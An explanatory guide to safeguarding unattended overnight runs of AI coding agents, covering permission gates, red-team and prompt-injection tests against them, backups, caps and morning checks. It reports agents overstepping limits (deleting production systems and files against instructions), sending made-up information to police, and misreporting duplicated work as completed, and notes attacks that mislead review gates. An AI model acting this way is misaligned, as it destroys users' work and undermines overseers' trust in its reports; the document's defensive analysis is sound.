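The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. Along with the request, it gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It could notice from a folder listing, for example, that a cleanup would follow links into live files. But instructions planted in a tool result can also reach the reviewer.

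Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, and the reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, which on an overnight run would mean waiting until morning.

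Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. Some of the refusals may have been right, though, since users approve things they shouldn't. Auto-review also refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It therefore missed 9.7%, compared with Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic used real actions, and synthetic ones may be easier to recognise. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of synthetic cases.

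They found attacks that misled the reviewer, and warn that it doesn't guarantee security. They also don't regard it as protection against a model hiding its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews, counted within one turn. The second limit suits long runs better than a fixed total. Twenty refusals spread evenly over 5,000 reviews would never trigger it, but an agent that began requesting dangerous actions would reach it quickly.

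### Tests by outside researchers

The first independent test of auto mode produced much worse results than Anthropic's own. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for server administration tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Each made the user's goal clear but was vague about which targets the agent should act on, how far the effects could reach or how risky the task was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

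Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Agents often edited these files when the command they would normally use wasn't available. For example, if a project file stores a server's settings, editing the file has the same effect as running the command. In tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and resources, auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions.

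Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. At that miss rate, with one dangerous call every 20 nights, it would miss about 13 a year instead of three.

Ji and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because they chose ambiguous tasks on purpose. They also ran the test in April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. But a short prompt for a nightly job may be more like their tasks than like a session in which the user keeps adding detail. A user can close part of the gap by moving files that control live systems out of the project folder, or by blocking edits to them with a fixed rule, which Anthropic applies before the classifier.

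Anthropic has also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared examples of successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though part of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had already studied.

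The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection. It wrote 72 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or steal passwords, and ran each one ten times.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a gate | Attacks that succeeded with its gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

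The attacks almost never worked on the Claude models even without auto mode, so the test is a poor measure of how much protection auto mode adds. For Codex, the share of attacks that succeeded fell by about two-thirds with Auto-review and its sandbox. Soon after the test, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

No attack on a Claude model in auto mode succeeded in 720 attempts, but these were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If a scenario nearly always ends the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 attempts than to 720, and the true success rate for similar scenarios could be as high as 4%. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

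According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on 26 August 2026 that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. A variation worked in three of five runs with one setup and four of five with another. Each step looked reasonable on its own, so this kind of attack is hard to catch for a gate that judges one call at a time. The samples are too small to show how often attacks succeed in general, but they show that zero successful attacks in a fixed set of scenarios is weak assurance against someone who designs an attack for this particular gate.

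Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is more favourable to auto mode. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity. But these rates depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its rate would be lower even if the agents did just as much damage.

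Manual approval is also a weak standard for comparison, as Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers showed. Someone planning an overnight run usually chooses between auto mode and no check on the agent's calls, and auto mode is clearly better.

### Gates based on reversibility

A gate can also check whether the call can be undone, without judging whether the user consented to it. This would help with auto mode's most common kind of miss. A force-push that overwrites a colleague's commits is hard to undo, whatever the user meant by "clean up the PR", so this gate would hold it.

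Waghmare and Sufi compared this approach with simpler rules on their recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two public benchmarks. The last column of the table covers 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task.

| Rule for requesting approval | Harmful calls gated, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Completed runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
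| Every write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility, with web reading as a possible leak | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Reversibility, with web reading as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The entire gain over the rule for writes comes from treating web reading as a possible leak. A rule that required approval for every write, and for web requests after the agent had read data, might therefore have done just as well without reversibility classes.

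The last column is the most discouraging for unattended runs, because the reversibility rules would have stopped 651 of the 770 completed runs (85%) at least once to ask for approval. Overnight, most of this harmless work would have waited for a person. Saving copies first hardly helped, because only 15 calls in the recordings were eligible, and 14 of those were in runs with planted instructions. These benchmarks include a lot of customer service, where agents often change bookings and orders, so the share of runs stopped might be smaller for coding.

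In September 2026, Mao, Qian and colleagues tested a narrower gate in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, which studied how agents respond when their finished work is wrongly blamed for a problem. In one task, the head of infrastructure blames a website's certificate setup for an error and asks the agent to sort it out. The setup is correct, and the agent has records showing why someone chose it, but the fact that would settle the question is on another company's dashboard. The agent should leave the setup alone and ask for more evidence. Removing the certificate would break secure connections to the site.

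Across 365 such tasks, 14 models running in Claude Code damaged correct work at rates ranging from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). The researchers then tried three remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, using four agent programs.

| Remedy | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.89% |
| A written rule to find new evidence before undoing verified work | 13.15% |
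| A gate that held irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed again | 11.91% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence | 10.82% |

The gate on irreversible actions cut the damage by about 72%, but the written rule alone cut it by 69%. Someone who can't install a gate may get most of the benefit against this particular mistake by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions. The gate's advantage is that it works even after the agent has accepted the false accusation.

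All the accusations in these tasks were false, so refusing to change anything was always right. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how often the gate would stop an agent from fixing a real fault. It could block many such fixes. POLAR, which refuses any change without a sufficiently reliable undo sequence, made the stronger models in its tests less successful at most of their tasks.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes another way to use reversibility. The gate runs the command first, records its effects, and gives a language model the command and the record. If the model approves, the gate keeps the result. Otherwise, it tells the agent what was wrong and asks for a safer alternative. In the junction case, a record of deletions in the live folders would have been much more informative than the script's text. The method works only if the gate can discard everything the command did, so it offers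 no protection once a command has sent a message to someone outside.

### Keeping a held call until morning

Gates that hold many calls are practical only if the user has a good way to deal with those calls later. In Claude Code, a developer's hook can return "defer" instead of allowing or refusing a call. According to Anthropic, this ends the agent's turn and keeps the call so that the user can resume it. Deferring one doubtful deletion at midnight could therefore leave the agent idle for the rest of the night.

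The gate can keep the agent working by refusing the call and adding it to a list. Claude Code triggers an event whenever auto mode refuses a call, and a script that developers attach to that event could write the list. The agent can also leave doubtful calls until the end, when nothing else depends on them.

Each entry should include the exact call, its target, the reason for the refusal and the state of the target at the time. By eight in the morning, someone may have added a new file to `old_reports`. If the user approves the deletion based on what was there at two, the agent will delete the new file too. The software should therefore compare the target with its recorded state before running an approved call, and ask the user again if anything has changed.

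Codex lets the user approve a refused action afterwards by picking it from a list. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer, which is shown the approval, can still refuse. The list holds only the ten most recent refusals in each conversation, so if more than ten actions were refused overnight, the earliest would be missing.

Some calls should always wait for a person. The manager of platform engineering at Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. An agent can write such messages overnight and leave them as drafts. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a gate that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the rest to a person through Slack. That design also works overnight if the gate holds those remaining actions in a queue until someone answers.

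A long queue brings back the problem of people approving calls without reading them. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, auto mode refused a call in roughly 10% of sessions, so a user with one nightly job might find something in the queue every week or two. If a gate held calls as often as Waghmare and Sufi's did, the queue would have entries most mornings. Grouping related calls would help, because one question about deleting 300 old reports is easier to judge than 300 separate prompts.

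## Preparing the run for failure and checking it afterwards

Even a good gate will let some dangerous calls through. Before the run starts, the user can limit what such a call could destroy, first by restricting what the agent can access, so that there is less to recover.

### Credentials limited to the job

An agent on a developer's computer usually works with the developer's own access. @IT, a Japanese technology site, points out that this can include cloud accounts, deployment tokens and connections to production databases. It describes an Amazon engineer who asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in a tool that tracks cloud spending. Kiro had an operator's permissions and chose to delete the production environment and rebuild it as the fix. The tool was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions. @IT draws on a series of incident reports by Docker, which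 sells software for isolating programs and so has a commercial interest in such stories.

If Kiro's credential had allowed it to edit code but not delete environments, it would have received an error message instead of deleting one. An instruction is a much weaker safeguard than a restricted credential. In another case, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software conference SaaStr, told Replit's coding agent 11 times not to change anything. The agent wiped his production database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records.

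The safest arrangement is a separate account for the agent, with only the permissions the job needs and a credential that expires in the morning. The user should then try something forbidden with that credential, such as deleting a disposable volume, and confirm that the server refuses. At PocketOS, such a test would have shown Crane what his token could delete. The user also has to move other credentials to where the agent can't access them.

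Restricting an agent's credentials limits the damage when it acts on the wrong target or tries to go beyond its job, but not when it makes a mistake within that job. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails needs permission to send them, and can use that permission to send a wrong answer.

### An isolated workspace

An isolated workspace is a separate machine, virtual machine or container that holds only copies of the files the job needs. Its home directory is empty or disposable, so no harm is done if the agent deletes it. Guillemot ran his cleanup test on his own computer and lost about a week's work, which an isolated workspace would have prevented.

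Some arrangements offer less separation than they seem to. Alkis Yuvanelis, a developer who runs coding assistants overnight, gives each one a Git worktree, a separate folder with its own branch. This keeps two assistants from editing the same files, but the worktrees still share one underlying repository. Like the mirror in the junction incident, a worktree is a separate folder, and that alone doesn't stop a program from deleting files elsewhere on the disk.

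The user can test isolation as well. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes agent software that runs several checks on itself at every start, trying to write a file outside the workspace, read a known file on the host computer and connect to an unauthorised address. If any attempt succeeds, the software does not start. Fokou built and evaluated the system himself, but the checks are easy to copy and would catch a setting that someone changed since the previous night.

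Isolation contains damage to local files, and contains most leaks if the workspace also restricts network access. It doesn't protect a service that the agent can still reach with a valid credential.

### Results left as proposals

Many jobs don't need to take effect before morning. A coding agent can leave a pull request instead of changing the main branch, an agent that handles correspondence can leave drafts, and one that cleans a database can produce a list of proposed changes. Yuvanelis's assistants commit their work to their own branches but can't push it to the shared repository. A fixed script pushes it, then opens pull requests for him to review.

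This limits the harm from wrong changes, provided someone reads the proposals carefully. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left most silent errors unfixed, so a user who merges everything without checking it carefully would let many of the agent's mistakes through.

A proposal can also have effects before anyone accepts it. On some systems, a new pull request starts automated tests that may use real passwords or deploy a preview that outsiders can visit. The user should know what the proposal triggers before treating it as harmless.

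### Captures confirmed before changes

When a change can't be held as a proposal, perhaps because later steps depend on it, the software can save the old state first. Fokou's system does this before file deletions, file overwrites, configuration changes and database writes. He writes that no action within the system's domain of control is "truly irreversible". That is true only if the saved state includes everything the call changes. In the junction incident, software built on the assumption that the script would delete only the mirror would have saved the 7,332 unwanted files but not the 48,218 that mattered.

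With a snapshot of the whole disk before the run, nobody has to predict which files a call will affect. Many file systems and cloud disks can make one quickly because they copy data only when it later changes. Capturing files before each call is still useful because the snapshot doesn't contain work done during the run.

Ordinary software should make the backup and confirm that it can read the copy before the tool call goes ahead. Leaving this to the agent adds a risk. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* mentions an earlier case in which Claude deleted a developer's whole profile directory while trying to back it up.

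Restoring a capture can undo damage only to files and records the user controls. Fokou recommends human approval for emails and calls to other companies' services. Restoring a capture can also erase work other people have done since it was made.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

A snapshot on the same disk as the original may be lost with it, as the Git history was in the junction incident. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) distinguishes a local repository from an independent backup. A backup should count as independent here only if no credential available to the agent can delete it.

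In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he restored everything from Dropbox's version history.

The history mattered because a synchronised folder alone is a poor backup. When an agent deletes a file on the computer, the service normally deletes the synchronised copy too. Baude may also have been somewhat lucky. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent asked whether he would restore the files from Dropbox or it should try again from the browser. If that browser was logged in to his account, the agent might have been able to delete the old versions as well.

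In October, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit was gone. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

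TV4 disputes the agent's role. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first reported a technical fault. Its programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. Later TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. The public still doesn't know what happened on the server, but TV4 has confirmed that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, at great expense.

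Baude's backup worked when he needed it, but Mastiff's didn't. The only way to know beforehand whether a backup works is to restore from it, so the user should recover a few files to a different location and open them, both before the first unattended run and regularly afterwards. The backup should also be recent, and one made just before the run limits the loss to one night's work. Guillemot had no daily backup and, as Tom's Hardware reports, pieced most of his data together from Git, session logs and other traces.

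### Caps on deletions, messages and spending

A cap stops a mistake from repeating thousands of times. The deletion script in the junction incident removed 48,218 live files in 103 seconds:

48,218 / 103 ≈ 468 files a second

100 / 468 ≈ 0.21 seconds

A cap of 100 deletions would therefore have taken effect within a quarter of a second, but only if something counted the files as they were deleted. A client that counted tool calls might have counted only one, because the agent's script did the deleting. The counter has to work at the level of the file system, for example in a program that watches deletions and halts whatever is causing them. It also has to check often, because at one check per second, about 500 files could be gone before it reacted.

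If the developer had set the cap at 8,000 to leave room for the legitimate cleanup, the script would have run for about 15 seconds and deleted at least 668 live files, or as many as 8,000 if it had reached the live folders first. Separate caps work better, with 8,000 deletions allowed inside the mirror and none anywhere else, counted by each file's real location.

The service itself is the best place to cap spending and messages. A $200 limit on a payment card holds no matter which tool or script the agent uses, and so does a limit of 20 messages a night on a mail account. If the client keeps the count instead, it has to store the count outside the run so that it doesn't reset to zero each time the agent crashes and restarts.

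### When a run restarts

Agent software often saves checkpoints, copies of the agent's conversation and local state, so that a run can continue after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets only the conversation and local state. If the agent sent an email after the checkpoint, the recipient still has it, but the restored agent has no record of sending it and may send it again.

Repeating a tool call does no harm if the call is idempotent, meaning that a repeat has no further effect. Setting a booking's date to 3 May is idempotent, but charging a card $50 is not, unless the server can detect the repeat by an idempotency key, such as a reference number sent with the payment.

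Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, explain why this protection can fail with an agent. An ordinary program can store the number and send exactly the same request again. A language model writes the request anew, as in their example:

1. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank transfers the money.
2. The agent contacts a service that confirms receipts, which Bob controls. It returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
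3. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.
4. The agent sees an unfinished task, makes up a new reference number and requests the transfer again.
5. The bank has never seen this number, so it treats the request as a new payment. Bob now has $1,000.

Bob could repeat the trick, and each payment would look legitimate in the bank's records. An ordinary crash at the same moment would have the same effect, without anyone being dishonest.

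In the researchers' test, Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, sent a simulated bank a duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test shows that restoring a checkpoint can cause duplicates, but not how often real restarts do. They also collected user reports about 12 agent programs, including reports of emails sent twice and tools that ran again on resuming. Some of the reports concern other faults, such as an undo command that affected unrelated agents. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a later test of five agent programs, seems fair in describing the earlier evidence as a proof of concept and an issue survey.

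Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also let it reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves one deletion with a single-use token, and the software later restores the agent to a point before it used the token. The agent then has the token again and can try to use it a second time. Zheng and colleagues were able to reuse such tokens in both attempts when the server checked only whether the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every reused token.

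The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restart, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent repeated a logged call, it would get the recorded answer and the tool would not run again. If the call differed in substance, for example by naming a new recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. The researchers haven't built it, so nobody knows how often the second model would misjudge a call.

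### Repeats without a restart

An agent can repeat a call even when nothing has crashed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services that sometimes failed to confirm a change. When the change had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in just 0.5% of cases, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of cases, because the agent checked, found no change, and sent a second request before the first one arrived.

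Waiting longer before checking helps if the delay is short. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of tasks right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited even an hour got only 84% right. An overnight run can wait longer than a person would, but few services publish a maximum delay.

Idempotency keys were much more effective. When Li made every service accept them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key in 432 cases, and none led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time or had changed it for the retry.

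A weaker model did worse with its own identifiers. In a pilot in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), gpt-oss-20b had to label each operation so that the software could recognise repeats. It often gave the same operation a new label after rewriting its code, and harm didn't measurably fall in 17 test cases. The agents in Li's tests could see their earlier attempt, but an agent restored from a checkpoint can't. Software outside the model should therefore create the key, save it before the call and attach it again after a restart.

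Even perfect protection against repeated actions would not prevent all damage. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of 143 confirmed cases, which gives a rate of about 25% (95% interval 16% to 34%) when weighted to represent the full set of runs. Twenty of the 30 were duplicates. In the others, the agent deleted something that belonged to the user or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the cases came from one simulated shopping service, and most of the models are old, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

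For a run that can send or pay, a cautious setup records each such call before making it and marks it as done once the service confirms it. After a restart, the software doesn't resend unmarked calls. It checks the service's records and, if they don't show whether a call went through, leaves it for the user to handle in the morning. This will sometimes delay an invoice by a day, which is usually better than charging a customer twice. The user should also turn off automatic retries for calls without a key. With these retries on, Li's agents completed 50% of tasks without a duplicate or an omission, down from 72%.

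### Why the agent's report is not enough

Yuvanelis (2026), in *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?*, describes a morning report from his overnight job. At the top was a notice of a quiet night with no tasks ready to run. Below that were twelve statements that work was "committed locally but the push failed", with a request that he push it by hand. No assistant had started that night, because someone or something had moved the assistant's program file the day before and every launch had failed.

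The false claim came from the script that wrote the report. The script checked whether an assistant had done any work by comparing the latest commit on the assistant's branch with the latest commit on the remote copy of that branch. A new branch has no remote copy, so the lookup failed, and the script discarded the error and used the word "none" instead. Since "none" never matches a commit, the script treated every new branch as having unpushed work.

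The job checked on each assistant only once a minute, so every failed launch was recorded as a one-minute session. It kept trying until it reached its cap of 12 sessions. Without the cap, it could have made about 180 attempts in its three-hour window. The same twelve lines had appeared two nights earlier, after real sessions, and Yuvanelis hadn't noticed anything wrong.

His repair saves the branch's latest commit before the assistant starts and compares it with the latest commit afterwards. This detects new commits, but it can't show why there are none. If the commit hasn't changed and the session lasted less than 30 seconds, the script reports a failed start, even if the assistant started, had nothing to do and finished properly. If the assistant works for an hour and then gets stuck, the script reports only that the assistant changed nothing.

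An agent's own account can be just as misleading. When Li's agents had duplicated something, they reported the task as completed in 90% of cases, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. Some reports are accurate and useful. Baude's agent, for example, named the files it had deleted and said it hadn't restored them. A user has good reason to check the run when the agent admits a mistake, but a report of success doesn't make checking unnecessary.

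### The morning check

The check should compare each system's actual state with its state before the run, using the evening snapshot and records that the agent can't edit. It makes sense to start with systems outside the workspace, because other people may already be acting on what the agent sent, while a bad file in an isolated folder can wait an hour.

1. Look at messages, payments, public posts and forms in the services' own records. Search for near-duplicates with different reference numbers.
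2. Look for new access: shared folders, accounts, tokens and scheduled jobs.
3. Compare shared files and live databases with the snapshot, starting with deletions.
4. Find out whether the run finished, how often it restarted, and which calls never received a confirmation.
5. Review the proposals and other changes in the workspace.
6. Read the agent's report and investigate anything that doesn't match.

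An agent may use services that the user doesn't think to check. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports Anthropic's disclosure that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent made-up information about an unsolved murder to an American police website while working on test tasks. Comparing files would not have revealed this, but a log of every outgoing connection would at least have shown that the agent had contacted the police.

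A comparison can also miss part of the system. Trofimov and Novikov's software initially skipped large database tables, so it found no changes to any shopping cart. They discovered the gap by testing the software on known changes. A user can do the same by altering one record, deleting one file and sending one message before a trial check. A check that doesn't report all three isn't ready. It also needs to be tested on a night when the agent does nothing, which would have exposed the fault in Yuvanelis's script.

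Searching only for repeated calls is too narrow. In the same study, a rule that did this caught 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all harmful recoveries, so someone has to compare the changes with the task. Software can list 40 altered records in seconds, but the user may be the only one who knows that just 38 should have changed.

### What the preparations cost

Independent backups and the morning check take nothing away from the agent. The other preparations restrict it or slow it down.

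| Preparation | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Limited credentials | The agent gets stuck if the job turns out to need other access |
| Isolated workspace | Someone has to prepare the copies, and the agent can't test its work on live services |
| Results as proposals | Nothing takes effect before morning, and a person has to review it |
| Captures | Storage, and a delay before large changes |
| Caps | Legitimate bulk work stops partway |

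For coding, these drawbacks are mostly minor. The agent can work on a copy, and delaying a pull request until morning does little harm. The drawbacks are greater for a nightly database cleanup, because the agent either needs permission to delete real records or has to leave the deletions for someone to approve. Captures and a cap on deletions for each table can make it reasonable to let the agent delete records itself, as long as no other system reacts to the deletions.

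These preparations work poorly when the job is meant to affect other people immediately. A customer who writes at midnight wants an answer before morning, so leaving a draft for later review defeats the purpose. The agent needs permission to send messages, and a backup cannot recall them. Only the cap still helps, but a cap of 20 messages allows 20 wrong ones. That may be tolerable when the messages are about opening hours, but not when they contain medical results, because a single message to the wrong patient irreversibly discloses private information. Large payments to new recipients and public statements in a company's name raise the same problem.

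Emergency repairs to a live system are also difficult because an agent that has to bring back a failed website needs broad access to the real servers, and its changes have to take effect at once. Limiting its credentials, isolating it or having it only propose changes would each remove something the job requires. The company can prepare a few narrow repairs in advance, such as restarting a server or returning to yesterday's version, and let the agent choose among them. For any other repair, the company has to call an engineer, even at night.
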